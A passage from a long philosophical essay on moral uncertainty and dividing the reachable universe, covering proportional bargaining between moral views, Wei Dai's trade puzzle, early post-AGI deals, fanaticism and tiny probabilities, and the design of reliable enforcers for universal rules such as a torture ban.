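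The most obvious objection is that many choices can't be divided. If you have 10% credence that you should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, you can't push him 10% of the way. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in their view. Here that means a 10% chance of killing the man, which one of the three philosophers finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. They also suggest an alternative in which the representatives bargain under the threat of a lottery that is never held, and we then do whatever it would be most likely to select, much as Newberry and Ord propose.

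They also reply to the problem of grouping decisions by suggesting that the options in a negotiation should be the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both her decisions at once, so she should, but nobody can decide today on a plan for the rest of their life.

The theory may also assume what it ought to explain. It is not obvious why a 30% credence in a moral view should entitle its representative to 30% of the money, when the money may matter much more if that view is true than if its rivals are. Kaczmarek and colleagues rely mainly on the intuition that splitting is reasonable. That intuition is strong for charitable donations but may be weaker for galaxies.

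### One star system in exchange for the rest

Whatever its foundations, the proportional approach gives a simple answer about carve-outs. A moral view is satiable if a small amount of resources achieves nearly all the possible value. Suppose that on one such view nothing matters except keeping the solar system as a home for human beings. On a linear view, all 10²² reachable stars are equally valuable.

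Someone with 1% credence in the satiable view gives that view's representative 10²⁰ stars, and someone with one-in-a-trillion credence gives it ten billion. Either way, the representative needs only one star, and the linear side loses 10⁻²² of its goal by letting it have the Sun. If the linear side already owned the Sun, it would trade it for any two other stars. Almost any agreement will therefore fully satisfy the satiable view with practically no loss on the linear one.

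The same reasoning applies to larger floors. Bargaining supports reserving a fraction *f* of the universe if the person's total credence in the views that favour the floor is more than *f*. For the running example, a credence of one in a billion is enough. When we instead averaged the views after matching them on the value of one star system, a minute credence in the linear view was enough to reject a floor with only local benefits. A person who finds the two views equally likely should therefore accept the floor under bargaining but reject it under this kind of averaging.

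The proportional approach can also help to establish universal rules. With equal credence in the two views, the satiable side starts with half the universe but needs almost none of it. It can offer the stars it doesn't need to the linear side in return for a rule that applies everywhere, such as a ban on torture. The linear side would then own twice as many stars, so it would be no worse off even if the rule halved the value of each star.

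However, under this rule a tiny credence is enough to secure horrors as well as a comfortable home. A one-in-a-billion credence in the view that other people's suffering is good would entitle its representative to use ten trillion stars to cause suffering. The other representatives couldn't get those stars back by offering more stars in exchange, because the owner would use the new ones in the same way. It seems that some prohibitions must be set before trading starts, and the proportional approach doesn't specify which.

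### How far trade can go

Deals between real people with different values may work similarly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay of *Better Futures*, gives an example in which most people are satisfied by a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both groups would consider the result close to the best possible, and the utilitarians would give up about one galaxy in 20 billion.

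A more elaborate version, sometimes called a stratified utopia, divides space into shells around the Earth. Life near Earth would stay familiar, but without extreme poverty or factory farms. Further out, people could live for centuries, change their bodies or live in simulated worlds. The most distant galaxies would contain whatever turns out to be most valuable, however strange. The plan relies on the fact that people with ordinary values care mostly about what is near them, while people with cosmic ambitions care mostly about quantity, and nearly all the quantity is far away.

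Not all disagreements fit this pattern. Someone who sees wild nature as an enormous amount of suffering and someone who thinks it sacred disagree about the same forests, and a distant galaxy is poor compensation for either. Trade also achieves little when two linear views disagree about the best use of a star. Forethought hopes that some uses might serve both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if the best use on each view is very specific, a compromise will lose most of the value on both, and each side will do about as well by keeping its own stars.

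Threats worry Forethought more. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat animals on a vast scale unless he gives her his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses his resources, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the outcome is worse for him than if they had never met. When bad things count for more than good ones, or when good and bad each approach a separate limit, threats carried out with a small share of the universe's resources could cancel most of its value. Scrupulous people are probably less willing to make threats, so they may lose out even if nobody carries one out. Forethought thinks preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, but is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that did so reliably.

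Trade can also fail because of politics. A majority could ban an activity that it slightly dislikes but a minority values above all else, and a universal rule adopted as a floor could do the same by mistake. If only a few people hold power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. Timing matters too, because people with modest needs might settle for little now, but once they are extremely rich, they may start to value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

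Forethought concludes that because some views need so few resources to be satisfied, we should aim to give them that small share. This is a strong argument for setting aside a solar system, or even a galaxy. It is a weaker argument for the whole billionth, since a satiable view by definition needs much less.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a problem for any method that lets representatives trade. The representatives could trade influence over possible universes as well as over decisions.

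Suppose you once thought it equally likely that the universe had 10²² usable stars or a billion times as many. The representative of the linear view has half the influence in either case. The other representative cares about matters whose importance doesn't depend on the number of stars, such as justice on Earth. They could make this deal:

| Influence of the linear side | Small universe | Large universe |
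|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 50% | 50% |
| After the deal | 0% | 60% |

The linear side gives up all its influence in the small universe for ten more percentage points of influence in the large one. Almost all the stars it can expect are in the large universe, so its expected total rises by a fifth. The other side's average influence rises from 50% to 70%, so both sides should be eager to accept the trade.

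If astronomers then establish that the universe is the small one, you should ignore the linear view, however plausible you find it, because the linear side has traded away its influence there. The ten trillion stars that a floor uses up would count for very little in your decision because the universe could have been much bigger. Dai left open whether people should act as if their representatives had made such deals.

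Every agreement in these theories is imaginary, including the ones that lead Kira to order lentils, so anyone who rejects this deal needs a better reason than that nobody made it.

Another reply is to honour only the past deals that the representatives would have made if they had known what we know now. Otherwise, people are stuck with the consequences of evidence they now know to be misleading. If the representatives had known that the universe was small, the linear side would never have sold its influence there, so the puzzle disappears.

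The problem with this reply is that, before anyone knew the size of the universe, the deal was better in expectation than no deal on both moral views. A policy of cancelling such deals once the facts come in was therefore worse on both views from the start. This objection resembles Gustafsson's objection to adjusting the scales to suit each decision. Cancelling deals this way would also make insurance impossible, since nobody would have insured a house if they had known it wouldn't burn down.

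The deal in the example also requires the other side to want more influence in the small universe. If its goal is a home around one star, its own share of the stars is more than enough in either universe, so it gains nothing by trading. The puzzle is more troubling when the sides compete for something scarce, such as money or political effort today, or when one side wants a rule that applies to every star. Cosmologists might still discover that much more is possible than Ord's figures suggest, so the linear side would have a reason to keep trading away its influence in the universe we seem to live in.

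### Agreements that have to come early

Real people face a similar choice about whether to make deals before they know how things will turn out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some valuable agreements are possible only in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve very quickly by automating AI research. Like insurance, these agreements have to be made before the outcome is known, which conflicts with the usual advice to postpone permanent decisions until we understand more.

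The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of winning control of 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Suppose also that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each government would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but an even split would give each 5,000.

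The surplus is what remains after each side receives just enough to prefer a deal to the gamble. It shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Once the winner is certain, a deal can no longer benefit both sides. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. Forethought shows that on these assumptions the expected surplus falls over time whatever the starting odds, because a shift in the odds towards certainty reduces the surplus more than an equal shift away from certainty increases it. The result depends on how the two sides value resources. If both valued each additional unit the same, each would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half the total, so no deal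 could satisfy both.

A guaranteed floor can be seen as a smaller version of the same deal. People who don't know whether they will have power later give up a little of what they might win so that they never lose everything. Once the winner is known, that winner no longer has a selfish reason to grant a floor, but can still do so out of kindness.

Forethought also considers bets on moral questions, which resemble Dai's trade. Suppose there is a 10% chance that total utilitarianism, or something close to it, is correct. Ava thinks resources will do a hundred times as much good if it is, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units. Ben sells Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected total rises from 50 to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. An AI system that both of them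 trust might judge who has won. However strongly Ava feels, trading with Ben can at most double her holdings in the case where the theory is correct, and even in a large market she can't increase her influence in a 10% possibility by much more than ten times.

Deals between countries are hard to enforce. A country that becomes able to defeat all the others can ignore sanctions and damage to its reputation. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken such promises. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither gains a decisive lead by cheating once, or jointly build AI systems that enforce the treaty even against their makers. It is more hopeful than not about these ideas, though nobody has tested them. Deals between individuals are also hard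 to enforce, because courts often refuse to uphold promises to hand over income that the person may never receive.

The case against committing early is that people would make the largest decisions of their lives before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A person who sells a claim to distant galaxies might make the same mistake and be unable to recover, since human labour may no longer be worth much. People who bet on moral theories may also find, after more thought, that they misunderstood the question.

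Forethought would allow some early deals, and most favours power-sharing between rival governments. It suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, cancelling deals that were clearly foolish given what people knew at the time, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A 10% limit would permit carve-outs a hundred million times as large as the billionth in the running example. It would not restrain a universal rule, which can bind everyone for ever without anyone staking any resources.

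## Do objections to fanaticism strengthen the case for a cheap floor?

If refusing the floor is fanatical, every argument against fanaticism is also an argument for the floor. Refusing eight billion people a secure life, in order to save a billionth of the stars for people who may never exist, can easily look fanatical. But in the philosophers' sense, a choice is fanatical only if it relies on a tiny probability, and whether this refusal does depends on the reasons for it.

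### Is it fanatical to refuse?

Wilkinson's fanatic prefers a tiny probability of an enormous good to a modest good for certain. Suppose we knew that flourishing people would fill the ten trillion stars unless a floor used them up. Someone who refuses the floor is then choosing a larger certain good over a smaller one, so objections to fanaticism don't apply. Bradley Monton's rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which treats very small probabilities as zero, makes no difference here either.

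One can still call the refusal fanatical in the everyday sense, because it sacrifices living people to a distant ideal. That may be a good objection, but it concerns what we owe to people who already exist. It would be just as strong if nothing were uncertain, so arguments about gambles don't affect it.

Nobody knows whether people would use the stars well. If the floor guarantees eight billion good lives and using the stars well would create 10²³, refusing the floor has the higher expected value as long as the chance of good use is above about one in 12 trillion. But someone who thought the chance was one in a trillion and still refused would be giving up a great good for something that almost certainly won't happen, which is clearly fanatical.

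Few writers on the subject think the chance is anywhere near that low. MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80% and thinks a surviving future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. On a linear view, figures of 80% and 10% mean that the average star is expected to achieve 8% of its potential value, so the expected loss from the floor equals the value of 800 billion perfectly used stars.

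An average of 10% could come mostly from a small chance of a superb outcome. The best feasible future is defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, so there is only a one in 10,000 chance of doing that well or better. According to an online summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below exactly this level. It is roughly the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day. But a one in 10,000 chance of a future worth 1 adds only 0.0001 to the average. Most of the 10% must therefore come from more likely outcomes, unless the very best futures are hundreds of times better than the one at the 99.99th percentile.

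The refusal can also rest on a tiny credence in a moral view. Imagine someone who gives total utilitarianism a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true and thinks the floor is obviously right on every view they take seriously. They refuse the floor anyway, because 10²³ lives are at stake if total utilitarianism is true. They will almost certainly have wronged eight billion people for nothing. Anyone who thinks the victim of Pascal's mugger should keep the wallet has good reason to think this person should accept the floor.

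The argument doesn't apply to people who take the linear view seriously. For someone with 1% credence in that view, MacAskill's figures give the loss a weight of 0.01 × 0.08, or about one in 1,250, which is eight times Buffon's threshold. Such a person may still be wrong to refuse the floor, but not because of fanaticism.

Supporters of a floor can be fanatics too. Beckstead and Thomas extend their argument to bad outcomes, where a reckless person will accept a modest loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Supporting a ban on torture would be reckless in this way if the only argument for it were a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody would fill the universe with torment.

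Forethought can argue for its enforcers without relying on tiny probabilities. It expects distant societies to drift apart culturally, and with so many of them, some will go badly wrong even if each one is very unlikely to. If each of 10²² star systems had a one in a quadrillion chance of creating mass suffering, about ten million of them would do so. The danger that somebody might destroy the universe is more speculative. One route is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys every particle it meets. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone could trigger it deliberately, which is not a tiny probability.

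### Three floors and four attitudes

Suppose that humanity has an even chance of using the universe well and an even chance of achieving nothing. Consider three floors, each of which uses up a billionth of the reachable stars:

- A local carve-out guarantees a flourishing society around one star whatever happens, and has no other benefit.
- A stabilising floor raises the chance of a great future by one in a billion, for instance by making rival governments less afraid of each other.
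- A ban on atrocities removes a one in a thousand chance that somebody will use a thousandth of the stars for torment, which is as bad as good use of the same stars would be good.

The table shows whether each floor is worth adopting under four attitudes. Under the low limit, a flourishing society around a single star achieves 0.8 of all possible value. The person who ignores tiny probabilities puts no limit on value but disregards any difference that a floor has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making. The bargainer splits their credence equally between the linear view and the low limit, and gives each view's representative half the stars to trade with.

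| Floor | Unbounded expected value | Low limit on value | Ignoring tiny probabilities | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local carve-out | No | Yes | No | Yes, but with far fewer stars |
| Stabilising floor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on atrocities | Yes | Yes, if good and bad have separate limits | Yes | Yes, unless someone has credence in a view that favours atrocities |

The first column follows from the break-even rule. The local carve-out gains at most one star system. The stabilising floor raises the odds by twice as much as it needs to break even, and the ban's expected benefit is 2,000 times the loss it causes.

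With a low limit, the lost stars are worth almost nothing, so any benefit outweighs them. The local carve-out gains 0.4 because it turns failure into a flourishing solar system. The ban gains about 0.001 if torment counts separately, but it makes no noticeable difference on the joint method, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit.

Bargaining sets aside fewer stars than proposed, because one star is enough to satisfy the limited view and the linear side has no reason to give up ten trillion. If bargaining starts with no floor in place, the linear side could veto even one star. Both sides here support the ban, but a view that values suffering would get its own share of the stars, so the ban is secure only if it is adopted before the stars are divided.

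The third column is the most surprising. Disliking cosmic gambles is not by itself a reason to favour the local carve-out, because there is an even chance that people will use the stars well, and no one proposes ignoring a probability that high. People who ignore tiny probabilities would accept the carve-out only if they thought good use had less than a one in a million chance, or if they also ignored unlikely moral views and had almost no credence in the linear view.

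The stabilising floor does worse than it does under ordinary expected value. There are three possibilities:

| | Great future either way | Great future only with the floor | Failure either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 10⁻⁹ | just under 0.5 |
| Value with the floor | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Value without the floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The floor is worth having because its expected gain from the middle column is a billionth and its expected loss from the first is half a billionth. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities leaves out the middle column but keeps the first, which has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of only a billionth. They therefore count the floor's loss but not its gain.

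This person counts a billionth of the value but ignores a one in a billion chance of all of it. Ignoring tiny probabilities changes only one verdict in the first column of the table, from yes to no. It can also change the verdict on the ban from yes to no. If the danger were a one in ten million chance of torment everywhere, the ban's expected benefit would still be 200 times its cost, but this person would ignore the danger.

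The result depends on what we ignore and where we set the threshold. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes, rather than improbable differences, does not affect the stabilising floor, because a great future is not improbable. The floor also passes Monton's threshold of about one in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance of throwing fifty tails in a row. It fails Buffon's threshold and the one in 144,768 that the mathematician Condorcet proposed.

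Even Monton's threshold is a problem for the cheapest floors, because the improvement in the odds needed to justify them can fall far below it. On a linear view, a sanctuary that uses one star system breaks even if it improves the odds by 5 × 10⁻²³. An improvement of 10⁻¹⁷ would be 200,000 times larger than that, but Monton would still round it down to zero. The case for the sanctuary would then depend on how it benefits its inhabitants.

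Whether a reduction in risk reaches a threshold can also depend on how risks are grouped. Suppose a floor reduces the risk of a fatal war and the risk of a fatal pandemic by six in ten million each. Neither reduction reaches a threshold of one in a million, but together they do. It isn't obvious whether to count them separately or together.

Kosonen has a more general reply to people who ignore tiny chances of making a difference. In her example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although it would almost certainly have been stopped if they had all fired. Kosonen concludes that people should consider whether they can make a difference together. She estimates that a gift of $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by only one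 in 10 billion, but a billion dollars lowers it by at least one in 100,000.

A reader of the summary objected that people can't choose what everyone else does, so a utilitarian has no reason to care about the chance of a joint success. This objection is weaker for floors, because a single treaty could contain the floor and a thousand other measures for improving the odds, and the governments that sign it choose all of them. They can reasonably ask what the whole package achieves, but then they should also ask what it costs.

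### Small costs add up

Taken alone, giving up a billionth of the future is cheap even on a linear view. On MacAskill's figures, raising the chance of survival by eight in ten billion would make up for the loss, and on Kosonen's estimate, about $80,000 of AI safety work would achieve that. The estimate assumes that the risk of extinction from AI this century is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of that risk. If it is a thousand times too optimistic, the price is $80 million, which is still a small sum for a government that is dividing up galaxies.

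However, a hundred million floors at a billionth each, or one for every eighty people alive, would use up 10% of the reachable universe. If all eight billion people each claimed a billionth for a cause they cared about, the claims would add up to eight times the reachable universe. A floor's small size therefore can't be enough to justify it, because everyone can make the same argument for their own.

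Benefits don't add up as reliably as costs. Starting from an even chance of a great future, floors that together use up 10% of the future must raise that chance to about 0.556 to break even. The first guarantee against destitution might calm a lot of frightened people, but the hundred-millionth is unlikely to calm anyone further. A planner who approves floors one at a time and expects each to help as much as the first did will approve far too many.

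The obvious reply is that governments could agree on a budget, with all carve-outs together using at most a millionth of the stars. That would allow a thousand floors the size of the running example, or 10¹⁶ floors of one star system each, which is more than a million for every living person. The objection is therefore serious only for extravagant carve-outs. Under a budget, people would also have to compare floors with each other, which is healthy, though those who negotiate first may use up the budget.

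A budget of stars doesn't limit the losses from universal rules, because those rules reserve no stars. These losses multiply, so if a hundred rules each make the best permitted use of a star 1% worse, the stars end up with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of their potential value. If the limit on value is low, it doesn't matter whether reserved stars or universal rules accumulate, since a tenth of the universe, or even a hundredth, would be plenty.

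### When the definition is wrong

A badly designed sanctuary around the Sun would leave other stars unaffected, but a badly worded universal rule would be wrong in every star system.

Even a ban on torture is hard to word. The space supplement to *AI 2040* asks what counts as a negative experience, and whether to allow one that is necessary for a very good life. The ban might forbid some of the most valuable lives if its definition is too broad, or permit torment in a kind of mind its drafters overlooked if the definition is too narrow.

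Suppose the ban in the table might be too broad, and that this mistake would make every star 0.1% less valuable. On a linear view, the ban would not be worthwhile if the chance of the mistake were above one in 500. I doubt many people would trust a committee to define torture for every possible mind with a lower chance of error than that.

If the limit on the value of good things is low, the priorities are reversed. A ban that is too broad loses almost nothing, but one that is too narrow could be disastrous if bad things have a separate limit.

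One reply is to make rules that expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or a set amount of computation. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law naturally expires after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms made other countries more willing to join the United States.

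But a floor is permanent by definition, and people want one because they fear what the powerful may decide later. A guarantee that lapses after 20 years does little to ease that fear. A better compromise may be to make the promise permanent and the wording revisable. For example, nobody could repeal a ban on torture, but people could correct its definition of torture. Whoever controls the wording could still make the promise meaningless. Forethought sees the same problem in its own scheme, where rogue actors could alter a code that is too easy to update.

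Revision also has a physical deadline, because as space expands, the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages from the centre and will then keep whatever definition they have. It is therefore safer to find mistakes before the ships leave. By Ord's figures, delaying departure for a 20-year trial would lose four billionths of the reachable universe. On a linear view, the delay would be worthwhile if the trial lowered the chance of the 0.1% mistake by more than four in a million.

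On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a reader of Forethought's proposal suggested how to run such a trial. Governments could increase people's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat, instead of giving everyone a share of the universe straight away. The reader estimated that it would take about seven more steps for people to reach their full share of the Sun's energy. This should expose loopholes that appear when people become rich, but not mistakes about minds built much later.

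### When the enforcement fails

Forethought hopes for enforcers so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. If 10²² star systems each had their own enforcer, each enforcer's chance of ever failing would need to be far below one in 10²². Forethought concedes that perfect reliability is impossible today, but hopes to get close enough with backups, error correction and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can't show that the specification was the right one, so it doesn't protect against a badly worded rule.

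Forethought suggests using different designs to enforce the same rules, so that one flaw can't disable every enforcer. It admits that using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and each region of space uses one design.

| | One design everywhere | 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one region fails | 1% | over 99.99% |
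| Chance that every region fails | 1% | practically zero |
| Average share of regions that fail | 1% | 1% |

On a linear view, a single design and 1,000 designs are equally good if each failure harms only its own region. If value has a low limit and the danger is that regions will be wasted, 1,000 designs are much better, because the regions that work are enough. A single design is better against a disaster that spreads, like vacuum decay, since one failure could destroy nearly everything. It is also better against torment if the badness of torment has its own low limit. So people who agree on the rules could still disagree about how to build the enforcers.

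A much less likely flaw could still matter more than the stars. In the earlier example, the ban is worth a millionth of the best feasible future. If a flaw in the enforcers would ruin a future that would otherwise have been great, a one in 500,000 chance of such a flaw cancels the ban's benefit. An enforcer may also have to monitor every large industrial site in its colony, so a corrupted one would be very useful to a tyrant.

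In reply, Forethought suggests keeping the enforcers' task narrow and varying how strictly they watch. It wouldn't matter much if a few people avoided galactic taxes, but monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough. Switching the enforcers off once galaxies have drifted apart would help too. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

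Such a time limit suits a rule against destroying the universe but not a ban on torture, because torture victims in an isolated galaxy need protection just as much. Adding enforcement later is also unsafe. Forethought warns that a rogue colony might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent after it, so the decision about enforcement has to come before the first capable probe leaves.

Local carve-outs largely avoid these problems. A sanctuary around the Sun needs protection in only one place, and its inhabitants could protect it themselves if defence is easier than attack in space, which Forethought considers possible but not certain.
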